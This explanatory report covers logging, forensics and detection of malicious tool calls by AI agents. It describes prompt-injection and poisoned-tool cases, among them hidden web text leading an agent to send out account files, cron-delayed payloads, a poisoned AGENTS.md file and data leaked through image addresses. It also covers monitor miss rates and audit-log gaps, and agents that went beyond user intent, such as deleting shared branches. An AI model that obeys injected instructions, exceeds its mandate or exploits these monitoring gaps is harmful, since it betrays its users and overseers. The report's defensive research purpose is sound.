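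The same revision removed session identifiers, which makes recording the content of calls more important. A shopping server that needs to remember a basket now gives the model a basket number, and the model passes it back as an ordinary argument. An investigator could use that number to find every call involving the basket, but only if the organisation records arguments.

Some systems also keep only a sample of traces to save money. Sampling works well for measuring speed but is unreliable for investigating rare events. If a company keeps one trace in ten, it has a 90% chance of discarding the record of a single malicious call. OpenTelemetry partly addresses this by recommending that a function for storing content elsewhere run whether or not the system keeps the span.

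### Keeping the original outputs

In ordinary software, investigators can often reproduce a result by repeating the request. But language models usually choose among likely words with some randomness, so the same prompt can lead to a harmful tool call once and a harmless answer the next time. The Coalition for Secure AI therefore advises keeping the raw output along with the prompts and settings. OpenTelemetry has a field for the random seed, but according to its description, reusing the seed only makes the same result more likely.

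The exact model version matters for the same reason. Greptime notes that an application may request "gpt-4o" and receive an answer from a specific date-stamped version. If the log contains only the requested name, an investigator may test a different model from the one that caused the harm.

Plugin responses also need to be recorded in full. A web page may have changed since the agent read it, and a malicious server can return clean text once someone starts investigating, so the stored response may be the only surviving copy of the injected instruction. A summary isn't enough because it can easily leave that instruction out.

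### Why skills are harder to trace

An MCP call leaves a record of the arguments sent and the response returned. A skill adds instructions to the text that the model reads, and the agent may never separately "call" it after that. The host can record when the skill loaded and what the agent did next, such as deleting a file, but it can't directly record which sentence in the skill, if any, led the model to do so. Noma Security, whose analysis Help Net Security reports, regards linking an action to a particular skill instruction as guesswork.

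A poisoned MCP tool description leaves the same gap in the evidence as a skill does, because both influence the model through text. Skills that contain scripts do leave some direct evidence, because the host or the operating system can log the commands those scripts run.

For skills that contain only text, an organisation can still save the exact version and the full conversation. It can then rerun the task many times in an isolated copy of the system, with and without the skill. If the agent deleted the file in 40 of 100 runs with the skill and in none of 100 runs without it, the skill would be the likely cause. Rerunning the task doesn't prove what happened in the original run, and it works poorly if the harm was rare or depended on something the log didn't capture. Some models write out their reasoning before they act, which can offer a clue, but that text may not mention the instruction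 that led to the harm.

### Protecting the log from changes

An agent often has its user's permissions, so it may be able to edit any log file the user can edit. Agent Detector has a mild form of this problem. It shows users a notice about unapproved agents and logs their acknowledgement, but any program running under the user's account could write the same entry. Canale and Soulis therefore don't treat the entry as proof that the user read the notice.

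A hash chain makes later changes visible. The logging system computes a hash for each record from the record's text and the previous hash:

- h₁ = H(record 1)
- h₂ = H(h₁ + record 2)
- h₃ = H(h₂ + record 3)

Here H is the hash function and + joins the two pieces of text. If someone edits record 2, its text no longer produces the stored h₂. If they then replace h₂ with the correct value, h₃ no longer matches, and so on to the end of the log.

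An intruder who controls the whole log could alter a record and recompute every later hash, or delete the last few records. To make this detectable, the system has to regularly send its latest hash to a place the intruder can't change, such as a separate account. If it does so every hour, an intruder can alter or delete at most the last hour of records undetected.

A hash chain can't reveal that a record was false when it was written, or that the system failed to log an event. It also seems to conflict with deleting personal data, because removing text from a record breaks the chain. A common solution is to store the content separately and put only its hash in the chained record. The organisation can then delete the content and still check the chain. Short content such as an email address needs a random value added before hashing, since someone could otherwise guess addresses until one produced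 the right hash. The organisation deletes that value along with the content.

### Full content against privacy and cost

Metadata can show that an agent sent an email at 14:02, but investigators need the recorded content to determine what the email contained, whether that included customer data, and which web page or document gave the instruction to send it. Without content, a company may have to warn every customer whose data the agent could have reached, because it can't tell whose data leaked.

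But a full log gathers much of an organisation's most sensitive text in one place, possibly including medical details, private conversations, and passwords that a tool returned by mistake. OpenTelemetry warns that prompts and outputs are likely to include personal data, and cites storage costs and regulation as further reasons to leave them out by default. Greptime notes that anyone with access to the traces can read content stored directly in them. An attacker who gets into the log may therefore find more data than the harmful plugin could have reached.

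A log that saves every prompt in full stores the same text many times, because the host usually sends the model the whole conversation again at every step. Suppose each step adds 1,000 tokens (pieces of words) to the conversation. After 50 steps, the saved prompts contain 1,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 50) = 1,275,000 tokens, although the conversation has only 50,000. Saving only the new text at each step would cut the volume by about 96%, but the log would also have to record each time the host shortened or rewrote the earlier conversation. Otherwise, investigators couldn't reconstruct what the model saw.

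Restricted access is probably the most useful compromise. OpenTelemetry recommends that organisations with sensitive data or large volumes keep content in a separate store, with only a reference to it in the trace. Engineers can then use the traces to fix slow or failing tools, and a few investigators can open the content when they have a reason. TrueFoundry notes that the separate content records in the conventions don't yet work in every programming language, so some tools may not support every way of storing content.

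Redaction removes secrets before the system writes the log. Agent Detector, for example, masks access keys in known formats, login details inside web addresses and the values of settings whose names suggest a secret. This kind of filter will miss a password in an ordinary sentence. It can also destroy evidence, because an investigator may need to know whether an access key that a plugin read is the same one that later left the company. Replacing each secret with a code computed from it using a private key lets the investigator match the two without revealing the secret.

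Retention limits reduce the amount of data at risk, but they can also cause evidence to be deleted before anyone knows it matters. Koi's public warning about postmark-mcp came eight days after the harmful version appeared, so a company that kept content for seven days would have lost its records of the earliest stolen emails. Thirty days would have been enough in that case, though a slower attack could outlast any short limit. Metadata costs much less to keep for longer, and it at least shows which machines used a plugin. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends setting retention goals when designing the system, before storage runs short. Companies also need a way to suspend deletion as soon as they suspect an incident.

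Another option is to record content only for risky tools. The July 2026 revision of MCP puts the tool's name in the outer part of each request to a remote server, so a gateway (a checkpoint for network traffic) can log which tool the agent called without reading the arguments. The list of risky tools has to include some that only read data. In ForcedLeak, the malicious instructions arrived through a sales enquiry, so a log that covered only outgoing messages would have shown the leak but not its cause.

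### When audit logs miss agent activity

On 4 July 2025, Zack Korman of the security-training company Pistachio was testing Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a company's documents. The audit log normally showed when Copilot had read a file to summarise it for a user. Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* reports that when Korman asked Copilot to summarise a file without including a link to it, the log did not record the access. An employee could have used this to read confidential files before leaving for a competitor.

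heise online's *AI assistant* describes an empty log entry, whereas the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1218* describes access without any entry. In both versions, searching the log for the file would not have revealed that Copilot accessed it. The flaw suggests that the log depended on the links in Copilot's answer instead of the files Copilot opened, though Microsoft has not publicly explained the cause. If so, it would be safer to record access when the system opens the file, so that the wording of the answer can't affect the record.

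Microsoft rated the flaw "important", fixed it on 17 August, and told Korman that it didn't plan to notify customers. According to Pistachio, Michael Bargury, Zenity's chief technology officer, had disclosed the problem about a year earlier. Korman argues that the logs of many Copilot customers are probably incomplete, because the flaw first appeared by accident during ordinary testing. That is plausible, but the number of missing records is unknown. Pistachio sells security products, but Microsoft's rating and fix confirm that the flaw was real.

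A second case involved Copilot Studio, Microsoft's service for building agents. Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) reports that, from at least 29 August to 25 September 2025, the audit log missed four kinds of administrative change. Someone with permission to edit an agent could have removed its login requirement, switched off its conversation log, published the new version and then extracted data as an anonymous visitor. The audit log would have recorded none of these steps. Datadog doesn't report that anyone did this.

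Microsoft fixed the logging by early October, and Datadog confirmed that all four events appeared. In November, two were missing again. Both were still unreliable when Datadog published in March 2026, although Microsoft's engineers said they couldn't reproduce the problem. One event records changes to an agent's login settings and the other records changes to its conversation log, which are the changes an attacker would most want to hide.

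Neither case involved a third-party plugin, but both show that an empty log is weak evidence that nothing happened. Datadog found its gap with a test that any customer can copy. It made each change listed as logged in Microsoft's documentation, waited 24 hours and compared the log with its own list of changes. Two events went missing from the log again after the fix, so an organisation would need to repeat such a test regularly and after major updates.

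Monitoring tools need similar checks. Until version 0.3.1, Agent Detector failed to link most agents to the names of the services they had contacted, and its developers at first blamed missing permissions. The program now lists what it couldn't examine and writes a summary after every scan, so a machine that stops sending summaries probably has a broken or deleted detector. Checking for missing summaries wouldn't have exposed the Microsoft 365 Copilot flaw, because the audit log kept running and left out only some of the files.

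## How well can software tell a harmful tool call from an ordinary one?

On published benchmarks, the better detectors flag most attacks, but they also flag several percent of harmless sessions (a session is all the tool calls an agent makes during one task). Real attacks are probably rare, so nearly all of these detectors' alerts would be false. Detectors do much better when they can read the content of a tool call instead of only its metadata.

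### Three kinds of detector

The simplest detectors apply fixed rules. A rule might raise an alert when an agent emails a new address, or when the fingerprint of a tool description changes, as it would have with Deadbugz. *MCP-DPT* (2026), a review of defences for MCP, describes scanners such as MCP-Scan that check tool descriptions for hidden instructions and later changes. Rules take few resources to run, and anyone can see why an alert appeared. But they raise false alarms, because honest developers also rewrite their tool descriptions and people email new addresses every day, and they miss anything their writers did not anticipate.

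Other detectors learn from past sessions. Some learn only from harmless sessions and flag whatever looks different. They need no examples of attacks, but they can raise false alarms because unusual behaviour is often harmless. Others learn from labelled examples of both harmless and attacked sessions, and may miss attacks unlike those in the examples.

A second language model can also read the trace and decide whether the agent's actions fit the user's request. Of the three approaches, only this one can easily use the meaning of the request, which can determine whether an action is harmful. For example, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an agent that tried to delete branches on the shared server after a user asked it to "clean up old branches" of some code.

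Language models are slower at checking tool calls than small learned detectors. *Trajectory Guard* (Advani, 2026) reports 557 to 735 milliseconds per check for three language models reached over the internet, against 32 milliseconds for a small learned detector. An instruction injected into the trace could also mislead the language model doing the checking. Anthropic therefore shows its checking model only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, leaving out the tools' responses and the agent's own explanations.

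### Zavrak's test on MCP traffic

Zavrak (2026) compared several learned detectors in *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*. The main dataset, RAS-Eval, has 605 harmless and 3,797 attacked sessions from 80 tasks, such as managing a calendar or searching a database. The attacks changed what the agent sent to a tool, what the tool returned, or both (82% of cases).

Zavrak first turned each session into a graph, a set of points joined by lines. Each tool call is a point, with a line to the next call. Another line joins two calls if text from near the start of one call's response reappears in the arguments of a later call. For example, if FlightSearch returns flight BA178 and the agent passes that number to Reservation, the graph links the two calls even if the agent made other calls in between.

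Each point also carries a numerical description of its call. Zavrak tried two versions:

- **Metadata:** the tool's name, the length of the response, and a number computed from the arguments that reveals almost nothing about their meaning.
- **Content:** 384 numbers for the arguments and 384 for the response. A program called a sentence encoder produces these numbers, giving similar numbers to texts with similar meanings.

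The encoder received only the first 512 characters of each text, so the content version would miss an instruction hidden further down a long web page.

A neural network then combined each point with its neighbours and gave the whole session a score. Zavrak evaluated these scores with AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen attacked session scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.

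The same type of network reached an AUROC of 0.64 using metadata and 0.917 using content. The metadata result varied across three runs, with a standard deviation of about 0.11, but the gap between the two results is much larger than that. Content probably worked better because these attacks mostly changed the text inside calls rather than the choice of tools. For example, an agent calls PaymentProcessor whether it is paying a thief or paying for an honest booking. OpenTelemetry leaves out content by default, so an organisation that keeps those settings would record little that such a detector could use.

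The graph mattered little. The best classifier was XGBoost, a standard method that combines many small decision trees. It used only the average and maximum of the content numbers across each session, without any links between calls, and reached an AUROC of 0.975. At its default threshold, it flagged 92.7% of attacked sessions (its recall) and 7.1% of harmless ones (its false-positive rate).

#### Why training and test tasks must not overlap

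A detector can score well by recognising tasks instead of attacks. Suppose most training sessions where the task was to set an alarm were attacked. A detector could then learn to flag every session with that task, and this would appear to work if the test included the same task.

Zavrak measured how much scores changed when training and testing shared tasks. Detection from metadata had an AUROC of 0.898 when sessions from the same tasks could appear in both, but 0.64 when the tasks were separate. Detection from content, which used another type of network, fell less, from 0.992 to 0.891. The main results therefore use separate tasks, with 70% for training, 10% for deciding when to stop training and 20% for testing.

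A detector might do better than this stricter test suggests at a company whose agents repeat the same few tasks, because it could learn what those tasks normally look like. But the test is the right way to judge whether a detector can recognise attacks in unfamiliar work.

#### Weaker results and limits

The classifiers performed much worse on a second dataset, ATBench, which has 502 harmless and 497 attacked sessions. XGBoost reached an AUROC of 0.758, with 64% recall and a 27% false-positive rate. The best classifier on ATBench, a random forest, reached only 0.784. Zavrak attributes the drop to subtler attacks and shorter sessions, which typically have two or three tool calls.

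Recall on RAS-Eval also depended on what the attacker changed. One of the neural networks caught 87% of attacks that altered both a tool's input and its output, but only 37% of those that altered the input alone. The 37% figure comes from a single run with 57 such sessions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 25% to 50%. Zavrak doesn't give the same breakdown for XGBoost. The weakness is still worrying because a thief may only need to change one input, such as an account number, and a program that compares general meaning has little to distinguish the wrong number from the right one.

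The headline result may also be too high because the harmless sessions came from eight language models, while all the attacks targeted one, glm-4-flash. A detector that reads content could score well partly by recognising that model's writing rather than the attacks. Zavrak showed that metadata didn't identify the model, but couldn't rule out that content did.

Evidence suggests that this type of signal depends on which model wrote the text. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) used the same sentence encoder to find failed runs of a customer-service agent. The AUROC fell from 0.805 to 0.547 when a different language model played the customer. Zavrak's experiment needs to be repeated with the same models producing both the harmless and the attacked sessions.

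Zavrak's detector also scores a session only after it has ended, so it could prompt an investigation into a suspicious payment but couldn't stop the payment.

### How other detectors compare

Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *TraceAegis*, describe a detector that learns from normal traces only. It works in four steps:

1. It sorts tools into levels according to the order in which the agent normally calls them. In a clinic, for instance, the tool that extracts symptoms comes before the tools for each department.
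2. It cuts each normal trace into short paths through these levels.
3. A language model summarises when each path is appropriate, for example that knee or arm pain leads to orthopaedics.
4. For a new trace, it checks first whether the paths are familiar and then whether their conditions hold.

Sending a patient with foot pain to an ear, nose and throat clinic would fail the last check, even if the agent had called the tools in a normal order.

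Liu and colleagues tested TraceAegis on two simulated agents, one for a clinic and one for company purchasing. Using DeepSeek-V3 as its language model, TraceAegis caught 96% of abnormal traces for the clinic and 93% for purchasing. The published precision and accuracy imply false-positive rates of about 3% and 7%. With Gemma-3-27B, the weakest of the five language models tested, it caught 71% of abnormal purchasing traces.

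Some of TraceAegis's improvement over a plain language model came from flagging more traces in general. On the clinic task, GPT-OSS-120B alone caught 78% of abnormal traces, with a false-positive rate of about 2%. With TraceAegis added, it caught 97%, but the false-positive rate rose to about 8%. The extra detections may be worth the additional false positives.

TraceAegis also caught 132 of 140 abnormal sequences that a technology company's staff had planted in a working system. Liu and colleagues don't report how many false alarms it raised in this test. The tested system followed a fixed series of five stages, which suits the method. A general coding assistant behaves less predictably, so TraceAegis would probably do worse with one.

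#### Studies that Zavrak cites

In *Temporal Attack Pattern Detection in Multi-Agent AI Workflows* (2026), Del Rosario trained a language model with 8 billion parameters and tested it on only 30 traces, half of them harmless. The model called 10 of the 15 harmless traces malicious, a false-positive rate of 66.7%, and the other five suspicious, so it didn't clear any of them. It caught 60% of the malicious traces. Zavrak's comparison table incorrectly lists the study's method as XGBoost or random forest.

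With so few traces, the true false-positive rate could be anywhere from about 38% to 88%. The cause is probably the training data, 90% of which concerned attacks, by Del Rosario's estimate. The model treated ordinary sequences, such as querying a database and emailing a report, as theft. Telling it in the prompt that most company workflows are harmless changed none of the overall results. The model answered 74% of multiple-choice security questions correctly, so such tests are a poor guide to how well a model detects attacks.

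Trajectory Guard is a small neural network that Advani trained on 5,752 harmless sequences of actions, although Zavrak describes it, too, as a set of rules. It learned to judge whether a sequence fits the task and whether its steps follow a normal order. It caught 86% of 3,802 attacks from RAS-Eval, but that part of the test had no harmless sessions, so a program that flagged everything would have scored 100%. It also caught 91% of other sequences into which GPT-5 had inserted wrong steps, with a false-positive rate of about 5%.

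Two further studies concern mistakes more than attacks. In *Detecting Silent Failures in Multi-Agentic AI Trajectories*, Pathak, Kumar and colleagues (2025) classified traces from a stock-market assistant as normal or abnormal with 98% accuracy. They labelled a trace abnormal if it contained an error, a wrong turn or a repeated call to the same tool or agent. The classifier received counts of all steps and of distinct steps, which largely show whether the agent repeated one. Metadata may be enough to find such loops, but Zavrak's results show that it isn't enough to detect attacks.

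In *TrajAD*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to find errors and wasted steps. On a dataset in which half the traces were abnormal, the model reached 82% recall, compared with 69% before this training. It also correctly identified the faulty step in 54% of cases, up from 6%, which could save an investigator time.

A language model without special training can be useless at detecting some failures. When Naagarajan and Streif asked Mistral-24B whether an agent's run had succeeded, it labeled 99% of runs as failures, and its confidence scores distinguished successes from failures no better than chance. Success in that test depended on the final state of a database, which the conversation often didn't show.

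Poisoned tool descriptions are hard to detect from a log of calls, which may contain only a normal-looking request to a trusted tool. *MindGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) instead examines the model's attention weights, internal numbers that indicate which parts of the input influenced its output. A strong link between a call and the description of a different tool suggests poisoning. The paper reports 94% to 99% average precision, a score that combines precision at many thresholds. Customers of closed models such as Claude can't read these weights, so they can't use this method.

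The results below come from different tests, so they don't rank the detectors.

| Detector | What it had to find | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost on content | Altered tool inputs and outputs | 92.7% | 7.1% |
| TraceAegis with DeepSeek-V3, clinic | Abnormal order or mismatched steps | 96% | About 3% |
| Trajectory Guard | Wrong steps inserted by GPT-5 | 91% | About 5% |
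| Fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model | Malicious workflows | 60% | 66.7% |

### Why most alerts would be false

Suppose a company's agents run 100,000 sessions and attackers interfere with 10 of them. With XGBoost's rates from Zavrak's main test, the company would get:

- 10 × 92.7% ≈ 9 true alerts
- 99,990 × 7.1% ≈ 7,100 false alerts

The precision, the share of alerts that are real attacks, is 9.27 / (9.27 + 7,099) ≈ 0.13%. Staff would have to examine about 770 alerts for each real attack. At five minutes each, reviewing all the alerts would take almost 600 hours.

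Benchmarks hide this problem because they contain so many attacks. In RAS-Eval, 86% of sessions are attacked, and the same detector applied to that mix would have a precision of about 99%. AUROC hides it too, because it compares attacked and harmless sessions in pairs, regardless of how common each is.

For half the alerts to be real, false alerts would have to fall to about 9, the same as the number of true ones. With recall unchanged, that requires a false-positive rate of 9.27 / 99,990 ≈ 0.009%, about 770 times lower than 7.1%.

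The rate of 10 attacks in 100,000 sessions is an assumption, since nobody has published a reliable figure. If 1,000 of the sessions were attacked, precision would rise to about 12%. A company that has just learned it installed a malicious plugin could therefore get much higher precision from the same detector by running it only on sessions that used the plugin.

Existing benchmarks are also far too small to show that a detector meets the 0.009% target. Even with no false alerts, a test would need about 33,000 harmless sessions to show with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 0.009%, and RAS-Eval has 605.

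### Reducing false alerts, and what it costs

#### A stricter threshold

The simplest response is to flag only the sessions with the highest scores. Zavrak doesn't report how many attacks XGBoost would then miss, but we can estimate this roughly. Suppose the scores of harmless and attacked sessions form two bell curves of equal width, far enough apart to give an AUROC of 0.975. At a false-positive rate of 7.1%, this predicts 90% recall, close to the measured 92.7%. The first row of the table uses the measured recall, and the other rows use estimates.

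| False-positive rate | Recall | Attacks caught out of 10 | False alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.1% | 92.7% | 9.3 | 7,100 | 0.13% |
| 1% | 67% | 6.7 | 1,000 | 0.7% |
| 0.1% | 38% | 3.8 | 100 | 3.6% |
| 0.01% | 17% | 1.7 | 10 | 15% |

Real scores may not follow bell curves, especially at the extremes, so the lower rows are the least certain. Still, if the threshold were made stricter with no other change, the software would probably miss most attacks long before half of its alerts were real.

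Naagarajan and Streif recommend using such scores to rank runs for human review. A team with time to read about 100 sessions could review the 100 with the highest scores. By the same estimate, it would find about four of the ten attacks, far more than by reading 100 sessions at random.

#### Staged review

Another option is to run a simple check on every tool call and a more careful one on any call the first check flags. Anthropic does this in Claude Code's auto mode, which decides whether an agent's action can go ahead without asking the user. A language model first gives a quick yes or no. If it flags the action, the same model checks it again, reasoning step by step.

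The second stage cut the false-positive rate from 8.5% to 0.4% on 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's employees. But the share of dangerous actions it missed rose from 6.6% to 17%. That share was measured on only 52 real cases, in which the agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, with no malicious plugin involved. The share missed also rose from 1.8% to 5.7% on 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

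The second stage can only remove alerts, so it can't recover an attack that the first stage missed. In Anthropic's test, it kept about 89% of the true alerts and 5% of the false ones. If it did equally well on XGBoost's alerts in the example, the company would be left with about 8 true alerts and 330 false ones, a precision of 2.4%.

Anthropic's false-positive rate is also per action, not per session. If errors were independent, an agent making 100 harmless calls would have a 33% chance of at least one false block. To limit the disruption, Anthropic tells a blocked agent to try a safer approach, and involves the user only after three blocks in a row or 20 in total.

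The miss rate can be much higher on difficult cases. besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports a stress test that used deliberately ambiguous requests. Auto mode missed 115 of 142 actions that went beyond the user's permission (81%) and blocked 22 of 111 acceptable ones (20%). Some of the misses occurred because auto mode lets agents edit files inside the user's project without a check by its safety model. Among the types of action that the model does check, the miss rate was still 70%.

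People can also serve as the last stage. *SentinelAgent* (2025) describes a language model that checks a graph of agents' actions, with humans reviewing its results to reduce false alerts. This works only if the earlier stages leave few enough alerts for people to read carefully.

#### Rules for high-impact actions

A company can also limit detection to sessions that include a payment, a deletion or a message to a new recipient. Suppose 5% of sessions and eight of the ten attacks include such an action. XGBoost would then produce about 7 true alerts and 350 false ones. Adding a second stage as effective as Anthropic's would leave between 6 and 7 true alerts and about 17 false ones, so more than a quarter of the alerts would be real.

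The drawback in this example is that the company never examines two of the ten attacks and misses one or two more in the later checks. An attacker who knows the rules can also avoid them. ForcedLeak, for instance, sent data out inside the address of an image, which a rule about emails would not have caught. The calculation also assumes that errors in the two checks are unrelated, but both checks may well miss the same attack.

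Rules can block an action or ask a person to approve it without using a learned detector. Anthropic found that Claude Code's users accept 93% of approval requests. Most of those requests may be harmless, so the high rate doesn't prove that users are careless. Asking only about rare, serious actions should reduce approval fatigue, but it leaves smaller harms unchecked.

#### Low alert rates in practice

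OpenAI's experience suggests that a monitor can check a very large number of sessions and raise few alerts. IT Brief UK reports that OpenAI used a language model to monitor tens of millions of sessions run by its own coding agents over five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, or at most about one in 10,000 sessions, and none triggered the highest level. Many of the alerts came from deliberate tests by OpenAI's staff.

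The monitor's recall is much less certain. It flagged every case that employees had reported separately, but the number of problems that both the employees and the monitor missed is unknown.

A monitor that reads only tool calls, however accurate, would miss a theft like postmark-mcp's, because the evidence is in other records, such as those of the email service or the operating system.

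## What does combining several streams of records add?

Some thefts become visible only when someone reads the records of several systems together. In June 2026, Microsoft published an example in which a finance team builds an agent to help analysts with suppliers' invoices. The agent can use a company database, an email connector and another company's MCP server, which checks bank details.

A developer then changes the server's tool description but leaves the tool's name and summary alone. The new description includes, among what looks like formatting advice, an instruction to fetch the last thirty unpaid invoices, summarise them and attach the summary to the tool call, supposedly to help detect fraud. When an analyst asks a routine question about one supplier, the agent follows this instruction. The server returns a plausible answer and passes the invoice summary to the attacker.

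| Record | What it shows alone |
|---|---|
| Conversation | An analyst asked about a supplier and got a sensible answer |
| Tool list | The bank-details tool has a new description |
| Company database | The agent read thirty invoices that the analyst may see |
| Tool calls | The agent called an approved tool with one extra argument |
| Network | Data went to an approved server |

Every row has an innocent explanation. Together, the records show that a description changed, that a question about one supplier then led the agent to read thirty unpaid invoices, and that a summary of those invoices went to the server whose description had changed. Cross-stream correlation means linking records from separate sources that belong to one chain of actions.

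The example is an illustration. Microsoft writes that such techniques appeared against company agents in 2026, but it names no affected organisation and describes no theft that was discovered by combining records. It also sells the monitoring products it recommends. One of them reports when an agent starts contacting a new address, which wouldn't help in this example because the agent contacts only the approved server, which then forwards the data.

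A full trace that includes the tool descriptions and arguments would be enough to reconstruct most of this case. To detect a theft like postmark-mcp's, a program could compare the recipients in each of the agent's calls with those in the email service's log, without needing rules for what an attack looks like. The company would only have to exempt any blind copies it had set up itself.

### How AgentSight links a model's text to a program's actions

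Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *AgentSight*, describe a free monitoring tool of that name for Linux. It joins what the model wrote with what the computer then did, in five steps:

1. **It captures the model traffic.** An agent encrypts the messages it exchanges with a model. AgentSight reads them inside the agent's encryption library, before outgoing text becomes encrypted and after incoming text becomes readable.
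2. **It captures operating-system events**, such as a program starting, a file opening or a network connection. It does this with eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small, checked programs inside the kernel, the core of the operating system.
3. **It discards unrelated events.** It keeps only those that come from the agent, from programs the agent started, and from programs those started in turn.
4. **It links the two streams.** It uses process ancestry (which program started which), closeness in time (an event within 100 to 500 milliseconds of a model's response) and matching arguments (a file name or web address that appears in both the response and the event).
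5. **It asks a second language model**, the observer, whether the linked events fit the agent's task.

AgentSight works from outside the agent, so developers don't have to change the agent's code. It also captures what happens after a tool call begins. An ordinary trace might contain only "run script", while the operating system's records include every file the script opened.

Zheng and colleagues tested AgentSight on a prompt injection. They told a coding agent to download and build a program whose instructions pointed to a web page with hidden text. The text made the agent read a file that lists the computer's user accounts and send it to an outside server, disguised as part of the build. AgentSight recorded 521 events and merged them into 37. The observer rated an attack as highly likely and explained that the agent's actions didn't fit its task.

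The drop from 521 to 37 means the observer, or a person, has about 93% fewer entries to read, but it doesn't measure accuracy. Zheng and colleagues report only case studies, which aren't enough to work out how often AgentSight misses an attack or flags harmless work.

AgentSight slowed the agent by 2.9% on average across three tasks. The slowdown ranged from 0.4% for compiling code to 4.9% for writing code, which took 23.6 seconds instead of 22.5. Each figure comes from three runs, and model response times vary, so differences this small may partly be chance. A later test by another team found slowdowns of 1.7% to 4.5% on similar tasks, which supports the claim that the slowdown is small.

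### Actions that run hours later

AgentSight's links depend on the harmful action happening soon and inside a program that the agent started. An attacker can avoid both with cron, the Linux program that runs jobs on a schedule. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that writes a malicious script and adds an hourly job to run it. An hour later, cron runs the script, which gives the attacker remote control of the computer.

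The agent didn't start cron, so process ancestry doesn't connect the events to the agent, and AgentSight's filter discards them. The delay is also thousands of times longer than AgentSight's half-second window. Matching the script's name might have helped, but AgentSight can't match events it has already discarded.

AgentLoupe, the tool that Bao and colleagues built, attaches labels to files and connections instead. When the agent sends a new prompt to the model, AgentLoupe gives the exchange a number and labels the agent's process with it. The label then spreads by fixed rules:

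- A program that a labelled program starts receives the label.
- A file that a labelled program writes receives the label.
- A program that opens or runs a labelled file receives the label.
- A network connection carries the label from the sending program to a receiving program on the monitored computer.

In the cron example, the script and the schedule are both labeled with the number of the exchange that created them. When cron opens them an hour later, it gets the same label, and so does the connection to the attacker. An investigator can search for that number and find the original request.

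Bao and colleagues report two case studies. In the first, this delayed job, AgentLoupe collected 165 log entries over five exchanges with the model and traced the connection back to the user's request.

In the second, one session wrote an instruction into AGENTS.md, a file that coding agents read for guidance. A later session read the file and, after an ordinary request, ran a command that printed the word "hacked". AgentLoupe used 126 log entries to link the two sessions through the file. This link matters for the clean-up, because an organisation that only stopped the later session would leave the poisoned file where a third session could read it.

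AgentLoupe slowed the agent by an average of 4.5% when the agent studied a code repository, 8.0% when it wrote code and 7.7% when it compiled a program, over five runs each. Without label spreading, the slowdown was at most 3.1%, so label spreading accounts for much of the slowdown.

Bao and colleagues argue from AgentSight's design that it would miss both attacks. They ran it to compare speed but don't report running it on either attack. They also haven't measured how often AgentLoupe's labels are wrong. A label can spread too far, for example when an agent edits a settings file that dozens of unrelated programs then read. AgentLoupe limits this by starting a new label with each prompt and keeping only a reference to the old one.

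A second tool, *Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026), also follows an agent's influence through files to unrelated programs. It slowed test workloads by 0.2% to 3.5%. Agent-Warden doesn't read model traffic, so it can show that an agent influenced a program but not which request was responsible. When a program that the agent started ends, Agent-Warden deliberately marks the program's parent as influenced, even if no data passed between them. This keeps short-lived helper programs in the record, but investigators will have to rule out more uninvolved programs.

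### When a link is wrong

A missing link between records leaves a question unanswered, but a wrong one can lead an organisation to disconnect a harmless plugin while the harmful one keeps running. Matching records by time alone is especially risky when several agents work at once, because two of them may start similar programs within the same half-second.

*ExecWeave* (Wong and Chen, 2026) leaves doubtful cases unlinked. Its tool links a command the agent issued to a program only if exactly one program matches, and it marks the link as inferred to distinguish it from directly recorded facts. In tests, the tool made no link when several programs matched. But when Wong and Chen removed the true program from the records and left one lookalike, the tool linked the command to the lookalike.

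Tools that take snapshots, such as the version of ExecWeave that runs on Windows, macOS and Linux, can miss programs that start and finish between snapshots. Wong and Chen tested this with a program that lasted about 16 milliseconds. ExecWeave detected it in 18 of 30 runs when taking a snapshot every 20 milliseconds, and never when taking one every 500 milliseconds. The snapshots also made test workloads take 62% to 409% longer. Those workloads did little except handle files and start programs, so an agent that spends most of its time waiting for a model would probably slow down less.

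AgentSight, AgentLoupe and Agent-Warden avoid this gap because the kernel reports each event as it happens. But they were built for Linux, and many people run coding assistants on Windows or macOS.

### How much joining improves detection

King, Zhang and colleagues (2026) provide the best direct measurement in *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*. They ran an agent through 4,047 sessions, some harmless and some with one of 17 kinds of attack, including tampered MCP servers and poisoned files. They saved two records of each session. The application record held the tool list, the user's prompt and the conversation. The kernel record held the system calls, the requests programs make to the operating system, for example to open a file.

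They then gave ten detectors the application record, the kernel record or both. When the training data covered the same kinds of attack as the test, all ten detectors did best with both records. When the test used a family of attacks absent from training, seven of the ten did best with both. XGBoost's AUROC rose from 0.750 with its better single record to 0.850 with both, and AdaBoost, a similar method, went from 0.733 to 0.840.

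The other three detectors did best on unfamiliar attacks with the kernel record alone. One of them, a small language model trained for the task, had the highest score overall (0.922). Adding records can therefore make a detector worse, perhaps because details in the conversation that help with familiar attacks mislead it about new ones.

The value of each record depended heavily on the attack. These figures are average AUROCs across the ten detectors, for familiar kinds of attack.

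| Attack | Application record | Kernel record | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secretly copying passwords or keys into a log | 0.586 | 0.976 | 0.970 |
| Planting a misleading reference in retrieved text | 0.906 | 0.703 | 0.927 |
| Reading stored passwords or keys directly | 0.876 | 0.882 | 0.978 |
| Manipulating the agent's preferences | 0.687 | 0.701 | 0.834 |

In the first attack, the plugin's code reads and copies the secret, so nothing about it appears in the conversation. In the second, the attack consists of text and causes few unusual system calls. Only combining the records worked reasonably well on the last attack, although that result comes from 29 attacked sessions.

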